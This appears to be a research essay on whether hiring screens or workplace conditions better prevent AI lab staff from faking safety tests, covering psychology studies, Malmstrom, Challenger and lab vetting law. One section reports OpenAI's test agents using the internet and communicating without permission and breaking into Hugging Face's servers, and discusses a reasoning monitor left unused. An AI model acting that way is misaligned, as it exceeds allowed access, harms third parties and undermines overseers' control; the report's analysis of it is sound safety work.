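The cash payments are the best evidence on money, but they concern the reward on offer rather than how much a person wants it. Countries that pay scientists per paper also differ from others in many ways. Among individuals, bribery in the bribery game was only weakly related to Honesty-Humility, which partly measures greed.

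AI staff have unusually large sums at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. But when nearly everyone holds equity, owning it can't distinguish the people who will cut corners from their colleagues. A two-day launch delay would also barely change the value of an engineer's shares. A bonus tied to the launch date would tempt her more directly, and the employer decides whether to offer one.

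### Wrongdoing for the employer's sake

The dark traits seem to poorly describe someone who breaks a rule out of loyalty, but one of them, Machiavellianism, may still be relevant. Castille, Buckner and Thoroughgood (2018), in *Prosocial Citizens Without a Moral Compass?*, surveyed 170 American employees and found that those high in Machiavellianism were more willing to act unethically to benefit their organization. Such people may see an advantage for themselves in helping the company, which would make them a danger both when breaking rules helps the company and when it harms it. The study was small and measured willingness rather than conduct.

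Most research on this behavior has looked at organizational identification, the degree to which employees see the company's successes and failures as their own. Someone who identifies strongly with her employer feels personally insulted when a newspaper criticizes it. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) expected such employees to do more wrong on the company's behalf. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* reports two field studies in which identification mattered in combination with the belief that people should repay favors. Employees with both were the most likely to act unethically for the company, perhaps because they felt they owed it something or expected it to reward them later.

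*Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) reports a more direct effect, from three studies in China and the United States. Employees who identified more strongly with their organization committed more unethical pro-organizational behavior. The link was explained by moral disengagement, the habit of finding reasons why the usual standards do not apply. An employee might tell himself that every company exaggerates, or that nobody will be hurt. The second study found a stronger effect among employees who thought their industry was highly competitive. The third, an experiment using invented scenarios, supported the same account.

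Of all the research on motives, this matches the launch example most closely. The engineer identifies with her company, the industry is extremely competitive, and she has a ready excuse because the model has failed every task so far. But these studies, too, mostly rely on what employees say. Employees are typically asked whether they would misrepresent the truth to make the organization look good, and someone who agrees on a form could still refuse to falsify a test result.

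A company could not easily use the finding for screening even if it were certain. Companies generally want to keep employees who identify with them, and at a frontier developer those employees may be most of the staff. Few managers would reject an applicant for the combination that Umphress and colleagues found, commitment to the company and a belief in returning favors.

### What AI staff say about the race

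When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team there, posted his personal view of why AI developers continue despite believing that their technology could cause human extinction. He named commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers". He also wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried, and that many staff desperately want to slow down.

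According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it and were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible. He also told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". It also describes research on information cascades, in which people repeat a view because others have voiced it. Marks and Benton have inside knowledge that most people sharing the post lacked, but they spoke after it had spread, and people who disagreed had reasons to keep quiet. Their statements are good evidence that the race argument is common at Anthropic,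 but they don't show how many people believe it or whether it has ever led anyone to skip a test.

In July, a larger group of employees from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had already launched an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) covered the launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month, and Nolan later put the number at more than 1,300. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

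In a personal comment added to his signature, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone. His colleague Micah Carroll worried in his own comment that competition between countries would make "margins for error" increasingly small. The signatories also include leaders of the competing companies, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

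Signing the letter is no better a sign of a careful employee than resigning publicly is. The letter is about everyone slowing down together. An employee can sincerely want that and still rush her own launch because she thinks a delay at one company only helps the others.

The race argument is also a poor basis for screening because so many people accept it. If 90% of staff believe that a less responsible rival will win unless their company keeps up, the belief may make all of them slightly more likely to take shortcuts, but screening for it can't identify the few who will.

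### Can a mission justify a shortcut?

Some employees could argue that the race justifies a shortcut. Suppose the engineer thinks the rest of the test has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a danger the company could fix. She also thinks a two-day delay would add 1 in 1,000 to the chance that a reckless rival gets decisively ahead. Skipping the rest of the test then makes sense only if the rival's lead would be more than five times as harmful as releasing the dangerous model. Someone who truly fears extinction might believe it would be.

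The calculation depends on numbers that nobody can check. If she estimates the effect of the delay at 1 in 100, she should skip the test even if the rival's lead would be only a little more than half as bad. If she estimates it at 1 in 100,000, the rival's lead would have to be 500 times as bad. An exhausted engineer who wants to go home can choose the estimate that lets her skip the test. A two-day delay at one company probably has very little effect on who leads the industry, so the argument for skipping the test should fail in most real cases.

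Even if her numbers are right, they support releasing the model early but don't justify lying about the test. She could tell the launch head that the test is unfinished and argue for going ahead anyway. The false record only prevents others from weighing the risk or disagreeing with her. Honesty might cause a catastrophe in some extreme cases, but an ordinary launch isn't one of them.

*Self-Serving Altruism?* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) reports experiments in which people cheated more when someone else also benefited, and more still as the number of beneficiaries grew. An AI company's mission is supposed to benefit everyone, so its staff might be prone to the same effect. But the experiments involved small sums and no danger to anyone, so they are weak evidence of how a safety researcher would decide whether to falsify a test result.

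Belief in a mission can also make people more careful. Someone who joined a company to prevent a disaster may see testing for dangerous capabilities as the main purpose of her job. The Dutch finding on scientific norms is consistent with this. But asking applicants whether they believe in the mission would not distinguish her from someone who thinks the mission is to build advanced AI first.

### Screening for malevolence

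In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) propose screening for a far more dangerous kind of person, someone with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. They argue that dictators with these traits contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could do even more harm with advanced AI. They recommend developing measures of malevolence that people cannot manipulate, so that institutions could screen candidates for very powerful positions, such as head of government or chief executive.

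The proposal focuses on a few critical posts. For these, as for the staff who approve releases, even weak evidence can reasonably decide between suitable candidates. Careful interviews with each candidate's former subordinates would probably reveal more than a questionnaire. Some of those interviewed may hold grudges, though, since even a manager who dismissed people for good reasons will have critics.

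But the measures Althaus and Baumann want do not exist. People can fake their answers to existing questionnaires, as they can on integrity tests. Brain scans and other physical tests are harder to fake in theory, but nobody has shown that they predict what a leader will do with power.

Research on ordinary misconduct may also be a poor guide to the people developers fear most. Roth and Klehe's results come mainly from the impulsive form of psychopathy, and a person who loses his temper and ignores rules seldom gets to run a large company. The patient, calculating form is more compatible with a long career and is less strongly linked to everyday misconduct. O'Boyle and colleagues likewise found that psychopathy was less related to misconduct in jobs with authority, though they call that result tentative. A test that developers validated on theft and absenteeism could therefore fail to flag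 a calculating executive.

Most safety shortcuts probably don't require malevolence. The engineer isn't cruel, and she would be horrified if the model hurt someone. Screening for malevolent traits would be well worth doing if it kept a would-be tyrant away from a powerful AI system, but the company would still need another way to discover that her test never finished.

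## Does the workplace matter more than the person?

The engineer's character and the pressure of the launch both contributed to her false pass. Psychologists often call these two explanations "bad apples" and "bad barrels". A company that wants fewer such acts can choose different people, or give its current staff less reason and less opportunity to cut corners.

### People, issues and organizations

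*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work and sorted the possible causes into features of the person, the issue and the organization. In all three groups, most of the reliable correlations were modest, between about .1 and .4. Machiavellianism had one of the stronger correlations among personal traits, at a little under .3.

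The "bad cases" are issues that make a wrong choice easier. People were more likely to act unethically when the harm seemed small, unlikely or remote, or when others did not clearly regard the act as wrong. The engineer's situation has most of these features. The model has failed every task so far, any victims are hypothetical, and her teammates might not care if they found out. If the model had completed even one task, the same engineer might have stopped the launch herself.

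Unethical choices were more common in organizations where people looked out mainly for themselves. Having a code of conduct made little or no difference on its own, but enforcing one was associated with better behavior. A frontier AI developer therefore can't learn much about its staff from the quality of its written safety policy.

Several of these influences predicted people's actions better than they predicted people's stated intentions. Kish-Gephart and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggested that some unethical acts are closer to impulses than to calculated decisions. The engineer may have seen an empty box on a form at eleven at night and filled it in without weighing the matter.

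Research on workplace safety compares the person with the surroundings more directly. Much of it concerns safety climate, employees' shared view of how much their organization really values safety relative to speed and output. For example, researchers ask staff whether their supervisor still insists on the rules when work falls behind schedule. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined these studies in *Workplace Safety*. Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015) later focused on personality in *A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety*.

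| Influence | Outcome | Approximate corrected correlation | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate of the group | Safe behavior | .5 | Christian and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Safe behavior | .2 | Christian and colleagues |
| Safety climate of the group | Accidents and injuries | −.4 | Christian and colleagues |
| One employee's own view of the climate | Accidents and injuries | −.15 | Christian and colleagues |
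| Agreeableness | Unsafe behavior | −.25 | Beus and colleagues |
| Conscientiousness | Unsafe behavior | −.25 | Beus and colleagues |

Beus and colleagues also analyzed climate and personality together. Climate accounted for most of the variation in behavior that the two explained. But agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism explained a substantial amount that climate did not, so personality is also relevant to safety.

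These studies mostly cover physical safety in jobs such as manufacturing, construction and health care. A worker who leaves off his harness endangers himself, while the engineer's shortcut would mainly endanger strangers. The studies are still closer to her case than the research on theft, because people often break safety rules to get the job done faster.

### Why the correlations don't settle it

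The comparison is less one-sided than it looks in the table, because in many studies the same employees rate the climate and report their own behavior. Someone who wants to seem careful, or who likes his employer, may answer both sets of questions favorably, which would make the link between climate and behavior look stronger than it is. Self-reports inflated the apparent validity of integrity tests in a similar way.

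Averaging over a group also raises correlations. Suppose a company consists of teams of ten, and team climate explains 5% of the variance in individual conduct, a correlation of about .22. If everything else that affects conduct varies independently from person to person, averaging cancels much of it, and climate would have a correlation of about .59 with each team's average conduct. The figures for groups in the table are therefore not directly comparable with the figures for individual traits.

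Accidents can also worsen the perceived safety climate, because staff may conclude afterward that their managers never cared about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Careful people may also seek out careful teams, so personality may explain part of what looks like an effect of climate.

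Other problems make the workplace look less important than it is. *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and O'Boyle, 2011) points out that research on counterproductive work behavior has largely focused on individual traits and perceptions. Researchers have had decades to refine their measures of personality, but far fewer researchers have measured how groups affect their members.

A cause that affects everyone equally doesn't show up in correlations. Suppose every team at a developer faces the same launch date, and the rush doubles the number of shortcuts. The date can't explain why one engineer falsified a record and another did not, because both faced it. A study inside that company would find that only personality mattered, even though half the shortcuts would disappear if the developer postponed the launch.

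### What targets do to honest people

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers assign pressure at random. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked students to make words from sets of letters in short timed rounds and then score their own work. Some students were told to do their best, and others were given a target number of words, sometimes with money for reaching it. The students did not know that the researchers could check their claims against their worksheets.

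Students who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than students who had only tried to do their best, even when no money was at stake. The effect was especially strong among those who fell just short, perhaps because claiming one extra word feels like a much smaller lie than claiming six.

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the students with targets were less honest to begin with. But the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a real job. The students had little to lose, the lie harmed nobody they could picture, and they would never see the researchers again. An engineer has more to lose by lying, and more to gain.

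There is some experimental evidence on safety climate too. *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports a trial in which supervisors received weekly feedback, based on interviews with their workers, on how often the supervisors talked about safety. Their managers saw the same figures. The supervisors began to raise safety more often, and in their groups minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Supervisors outside the program showed no such change in behavior. The program did not involve hiring or rejecting anyone, but earplug use is much easier to check than the judgment of someone reviewing a model's answers.

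A rough calculation suggests that a slight improvement in working conditions could match a screening test. Suppose the company of 5,000 staff has a base rate of 10% and uses an integrity test with a validity of .15. If it dismisses the 500 people with the worst scores and hires unscreened replacements, the number who would cut a corner falls from 500 to about 474. A change in working conditions would achieve the same result if it lowered everyone's tendency to cut corners by 0.03 standard deviations. Lowering it by a quarter of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a small effect, would reduce the number to about 314.

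Screening compares better when a company can choose among many applicants. Hiring the 500 best scorers out of 5,000 is equivalent to lowering the tendency to cut corners by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. So whether the workplace matters more than the person depends partly on how many suitable people want the job. It also depends on how much a longer deadline would change behavior at an AI developer, which nobody knows.

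### Malmstrom and Challenger

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana operates nuclear missiles. Its launch officers were certified under the military's nuclear reliability program and took monthly knowledge tests. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that investigators looking into illegal drug use had discovered officers sharing test answers by text message. The Air Force soon implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews, in cheating or in knowing about it and saying nothing.

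The pass mark was 90%, and most of the officers could apparently have reached it honestly. But commanders used the scores to compare people for promotion, so officers felt they needed 100%. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, concluded that they had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass. The Air Force removed nine commanders and began grading the monthly tests as pass or fail, which took away much of the reason to cheat.

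The reliability program is unlikely to have admitted so many dishonest people to one base by chance. Experienced colleagues would have offered a new officer answers as a favor, and refusing would have meant a lower score and perhaps a reputation for disloyalty. Character probably still mattered somewhat, because the other half of the crews were not implicated. Nobody compared the two halves on any screening measure, so we can't tell from this case whether a test could have distinguished them.

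NASA had selected its engineers carefully for their expertise, though not through a program like that. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals that had stiffened in the cold.

Engineers had first found damage to one of these seals in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it look more normal. When a seal burned a third of the way through, officials treated the remaining two thirds as a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning because the seal was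 not supposed to burn at all.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice over the engineers' objections.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of damage the "normalization of deviance". In her view, NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures and recorded their reasons, while their idea of an acceptable risk drifted. She rejects the popular idea that ruthless managers knowingly broke the rules. The investigating commission put more emphasis on the pressure to keep to an ambitious flight schedule. If Vaughan is right, much of what went wrong doesn't count as cutting a safety corner, because the people involved didn't believe they were skipping anything,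 whereas the officers at Malmstrom knew they were cheating.

The engineer's team could drift in the same direction. If the team records a pass after two thirds of a test and nothing bad happens, stopping at half may seem reasonable next time. After five launches, a new colleague might learn that "finished" means half finished. He could then record a pass with a clear conscience, leaving an honesty test with nothing to detect.

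Famous failures like these show that careful selection isn't enough to stop good staff from giving in to a bad workplace, though we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### The alarm of June 27

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

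| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not grasp what this meant |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An internal service had failed the day before | The security team opened an incident and made repairs, and testing resumed |
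| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| July 19 to 21 | A second alarm | OpenAI began stopping the tests, found that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly |

OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its own summary, published the same day, it replaced "could" with "should". By writing "should", OpenAI accepted that it had failed, whereas "could" leaves open the possibility that everyone did a reasonable job with the information they had.

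The decision on June 27 looks worst in hindsight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* sets it beside the sighting in May, and together they look damning. But the people on call that day may not have known about the earlier sighting. An alarm about odd behavior is also less surprising during a test of hacking ability, which is partly meant to elicit such behavior. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they skipped a required step or recorded anything false. By the strict definition, they made a judgment that turned out badly, which is different from the engineer's false pass.

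OpenAI mostly blames its procedures for the slow response. It says that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that it is still reviewing the practices behind them. It also had software that reads models' written-out reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

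Staff accounts point to haste, including those in The Straits Times of executives hurrying tests along. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called his former colleagues smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

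Robinson's account supports the workplace explanation, and he had little reason to flatter the people he was leaving. But he is only one former employee, and nothing public shows that the staff on call on June 27 had a release date in mind. OpenAI's explanation is convenient for the company in one respect, because it blames a faulty procedure and so nobody has to resign. Outsiders have not supplied the missing evidence. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the sighting in May, the alarm in June and the decision to resume testing after July 5.

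### Would a hiring test have changed those decisions?

An integrity test or clearance investigation would probably have made no difference, since there is no public evidence that the staff involved were dishonest or disloyal.

A test of caution is more promising. If OpenAI had measured how readily applicants stop a process when they are unsure, and had put the most cautious people on call, one of them might have halted the run on June 27. But suppose eight people took turns on call, all of whom would have let the run continue, and better hiring had replaced one of them with someone more cautious. The chance that the new hire was on duty that day would be one in eight. The new hire might also have stopped dozens of harmless runs by then, and learned from colleagues' irritation to stop fewer.

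Hiring would have helped even less with the information from May. The team that saw the first signs noticed the right thing, but the leaders who needed to understand it in July didn't understand it. A more assertive employee might have kept raising the matter until someone listened, but a company that needed such a person on every team would be relying on luck.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff are therefore supposed to interrupt colleagues' work even when they are unsure, whatever their personality, whereas before someone had to be sure enough to do it. Following the rule two days before a launch will still take some nerve, and it would have helped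 on June 27 only if the company had classed that alarm as one of the most severe.

OpenAI later paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson resigned, the company shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests. OpenAI can't have replaced most of its workforce in three months, so largely the same people were making more cautious decisions. Fear of another incident, angry regulators and new rules had all changed their situation. The incident may have changed the people as well, so the comparison is crude.

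### How workplaces choose their people

Person and workplace are not fully separate causes, because each shapes the other. Schneider (1987) argued in *The People Make the Place* that organizations fill up with similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that suit them, managers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) later compared about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations and found that those in the same organization tended to have similar personalities.

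At an AI developer, engineers who hate rushing may never apply, and interviewers who enjoy a fast pace may prefer candidates who do too. Attrition alone could change a workforce quite quickly. Suppose a fifth of the staff, and a fifth of all new hires, would object to a rushed launch. If 30% of the objectors leave each year but only 10% of everyone else, objectors make up about 13% of the staff after three years, without any screening. Robinson's resignation is an example of attrition. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the same time may be another, though the company denies that their views on safety played any part in the dismissals (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

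If Schneider is right, a poor safety climate partly results from years of hiring and departures. A new policy may then change the climate less than its designers hope. Hiring new people may also have less effect than hoped, since those who dislike the place are likely to leave.

Circumstances also determine how much personality can matter. When software blocks engineers from recording a pass until the test has finished, careless and careful engineers produce the same record. If a manager orders everyone to skip the test, most will probably obey, which again makes their differences hard to see. Personality can matter most when an engineer is able to skip the test, nobody has told her to, and nobody will check.

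Pressure can also reveal differences between people. Two engineers may both finish every test when work is slow, one because she cares about the result and the other because he has nothing else to do. Their records would be identical until a launch put them under pressure. Accurate references from a slower-moving employer might therefore be of little help in predicting how an applicant will behave at a frontier developer.

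Screening can also affect the workplace by making managers too confident, as the FBI was about Robert Hanssen. At an AI company, a manager might reason that carefully vetted engineers do not need their test records checked. Suppose audits find half of all shortcuts in the company of 5,000, so that 250 of the 500 corner-cutters go undetected. Replacing the 500 worst scorers leaves about 474 corner-cutters, of whom 237 go undetected. If managers then relax and the audits find only 45%, about 261 go undetected, which is more than before the company started screening.

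### Individuals who change the workplace

Defenders of screening can reply that a workplace depends partly on who is hired. *How When and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps et al., 2006) argues that a single negative member can damage group processes such as cooperation. If so, studies that count only each person's own misconduct understate what a company gains by keeping the worst people out.

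*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) supports part of this argument. In the experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University solved number puzzles and paid themselves for each correct answer. In some sessions, an actor announced after about a minute that he had solved everything, which was plainly impossible, and left with all the money. Cheating increased when he seemed to be a fellow student and decreased when he wore a T-shirt from the rival University of Pittsburgh. People apparently followed the example of someone they saw as part of their own group, so a respected teammate who skips tests may have a worse effect on colleagues than an unpopular one.

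The engineer is probably cheerful, helpful and well liked, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a bad apple but might lead her colleagues to copy her. They can't copy her false pass, because they don't know about it. She is more likely to influence them through small remarks, such as telling a new colleague that nobody waits for the last few tasks.

Leaders have more influence than anyone else because they set launch dates, decide who can stop a test, and choose whom to promote. *How Low Does Ethical Leadership Flow?* (Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 904 employees and 195 managers and found less misconduct in departments whose top managers and supervisors behaved ethically. Top managers appeared to influence employees through the supervisors below them. The survey can't rule out that well-behaved departments make their leaders look good, but a real effect of leadership is more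 plausible given Zohar's trial, in which work became safer after an intervention changed what supervisors did.

One person can therefore be both a bad hire and the main influence on how a workplace behaves. Suppose the head of a launch has 200 staff, and his impatience raises the share who would cut a corner from 10% to 15%. He has added ten corner-cutters, while rejecting one corner-cutting engineer at the hiring stage would have removed only one. If screening worked equally well at every level, a company would benefit most from screening its senior leaders.

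Screening is also hardest to use for leaders, because there are few candidates and nobody has shown that a test can pick out leaders who will protect safety under commercial pressure. Replacing a launch head leaves the incentives in place, so a successor promised the same bonus for the same Thursday release may soon become impatient too.

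## What do AI developers check now, and what could they add?

Frontier AI developers publish little about how they vet staff. Job advertisements, press reports and a securities filing suggest that the companies mostly look for spies, thieves and people who leak secrets.

### Guarding against spies and thieves

Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times also found that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices.

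Counterintelligence hiring has grown quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

Job advertisements give some idea of what insider-risk staff at AI developers look for. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* describes someone who analyzes computer logs and interviews employees to protect the company's people, data and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Security engineer insider threat detection and response* lists abuse of access, theft of intellectual property and new risks within AI infrastructure. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Secure manufacturing and stealth investigator*, adds leaks and threats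 from suppliers. None of the three mentions falsified test results or skipped safety checks.

These advertisements are for jobs on security teams, and other staff may well look into safety conduct. For example, OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to investigating potential noncompliance. But neither company is known to screen applicants for how they would handle an unfinished safety test.

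In the securities filing it made before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that governments and competitors could pressure employees. A company can expose many impostors by checking documents carefully and meeting applicants in person, without predicting anyone's behavior. The engineer in the launch example would pass these checks because she applied under her own name.

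### Vetting by level of access

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and improving data center security. The memorandum does not describe the vetting, and its stated purpose is to secure the most advanced AI technologies.

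A week later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

In response to this episode, Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI companies should keep hiring foreign researchers and vet people more deeply when their access could cause more harm. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries. The few who could disable a model's safeguards or copy its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)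 would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, has drafted a more detailed scheme. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, vetters would also interview the person and their references. Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.

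The draft is meant to defend against attacks by the world's most capable governments, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against such opponents without government help. Companies cannot search intelligence files, for instance.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten areas that more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society considered most important. They also discussed vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities, but it did not make the list. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell technical security services, though the rankings came from the people they consulted.

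Khawam and Schnabel's proposal would place the engineer in the middle group because she tests models for dangerous capabilities. A vetter would ask whether she travels to certain countries or has business partners there. If she has no such ties, she would pass, but the vetter would not learn how she handles an unfinished test.

### What the law allows

The chief security officer of Verkada, which makes security cameras, suggests going further. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, he recommends that companies whose work affects national security examine applicants' finances and social media and, if necessary, give them a polygraph test.

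The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from even asking applicants to take a polygraph test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or sabotage, may ask a current employee to take one if she had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects her, but she can refuse. Because it requires a loss, this exception would be a poor fit for a falsely recorded pass on a safety test that helped the company launch on time. The federal government may also test the staff of some defense and intelligence contractors. The act does not cover written integrity tests, but Massachusetts extends its own lie detector ban to written examinations meant to detect dishonesty.

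US law limits psychological testing. Martin and Mercer note that rigorous security programs may assess mental health to find people who could become a threat. But the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may require one only if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. An examination of current staff must be related to the job and necessary for the business.

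A test that can reveal a mental disorder is a medical examination, but a questionnaire about honesty or habits generally is not. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against Rent-A-Center, a furniture rental chain, for using questions from a well-known psychiatric questionnaire to choose managers. A developer that screened candidates for psychopathy could face the same legal problem.

Vetting for foreign influence can also become illegal discrimination. Federal law bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and from rejecting many non-citizens, such as permanent residents and refugees, because of their citizenship status. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires a restriction. Export rules restrict who may see certain technology, but companies sometimes apply them too broadly. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice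 Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

Even a neutral question about relatives abroad will mostly affect immigrants, and frontier developers employ many of them. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. If few of those affected would spy, the question would mostly burden loyal staff.

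California, where most frontier developers are headquartered, regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a suspected spy its assessment of her. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send companies only a recommendation. That would solve the company's problem, but an innocent applicant might never learn that officials had confused her with someone else.

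Europe's limits are broader. The General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect only what they need. Regulators rarely accept consent as the basis, since applicants can hardly refuse. The regulation also gives extra protection to information about health, ethnic origin and political opinions, limits the use of criminal records, and restricts decisions made entirely by software. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions and treats AI tools for judging job applicants as high-risk. In Germany, works councils, which represent staff, must approve personnel questionnaires. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has kept similar data protection rules to the EU's.

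These laws allow a developer to ask every applicant for the same job how they handled a conflict between a deadline and a check.

### Tools closer to safety work

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A developer might ask, "Tell me about a time when a check you were responsible for threatened a deadline. What did you do, and who did you tell?" Structured interviews ranked first among hiring methods for predicting job performance in the revised estimates, but those estimates did not cover falsification of records.

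Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, found that more than 90% of undergraduate job candidates faked their interview answers to some degree, though fewer did anything close to lying. Questions about past behavior were harder to fake than questions about imaginary situations, probably because an interviewer can probe the details of a real event. But if the engineer had never falsified a result before this launch, she could pass by answering truthfully.

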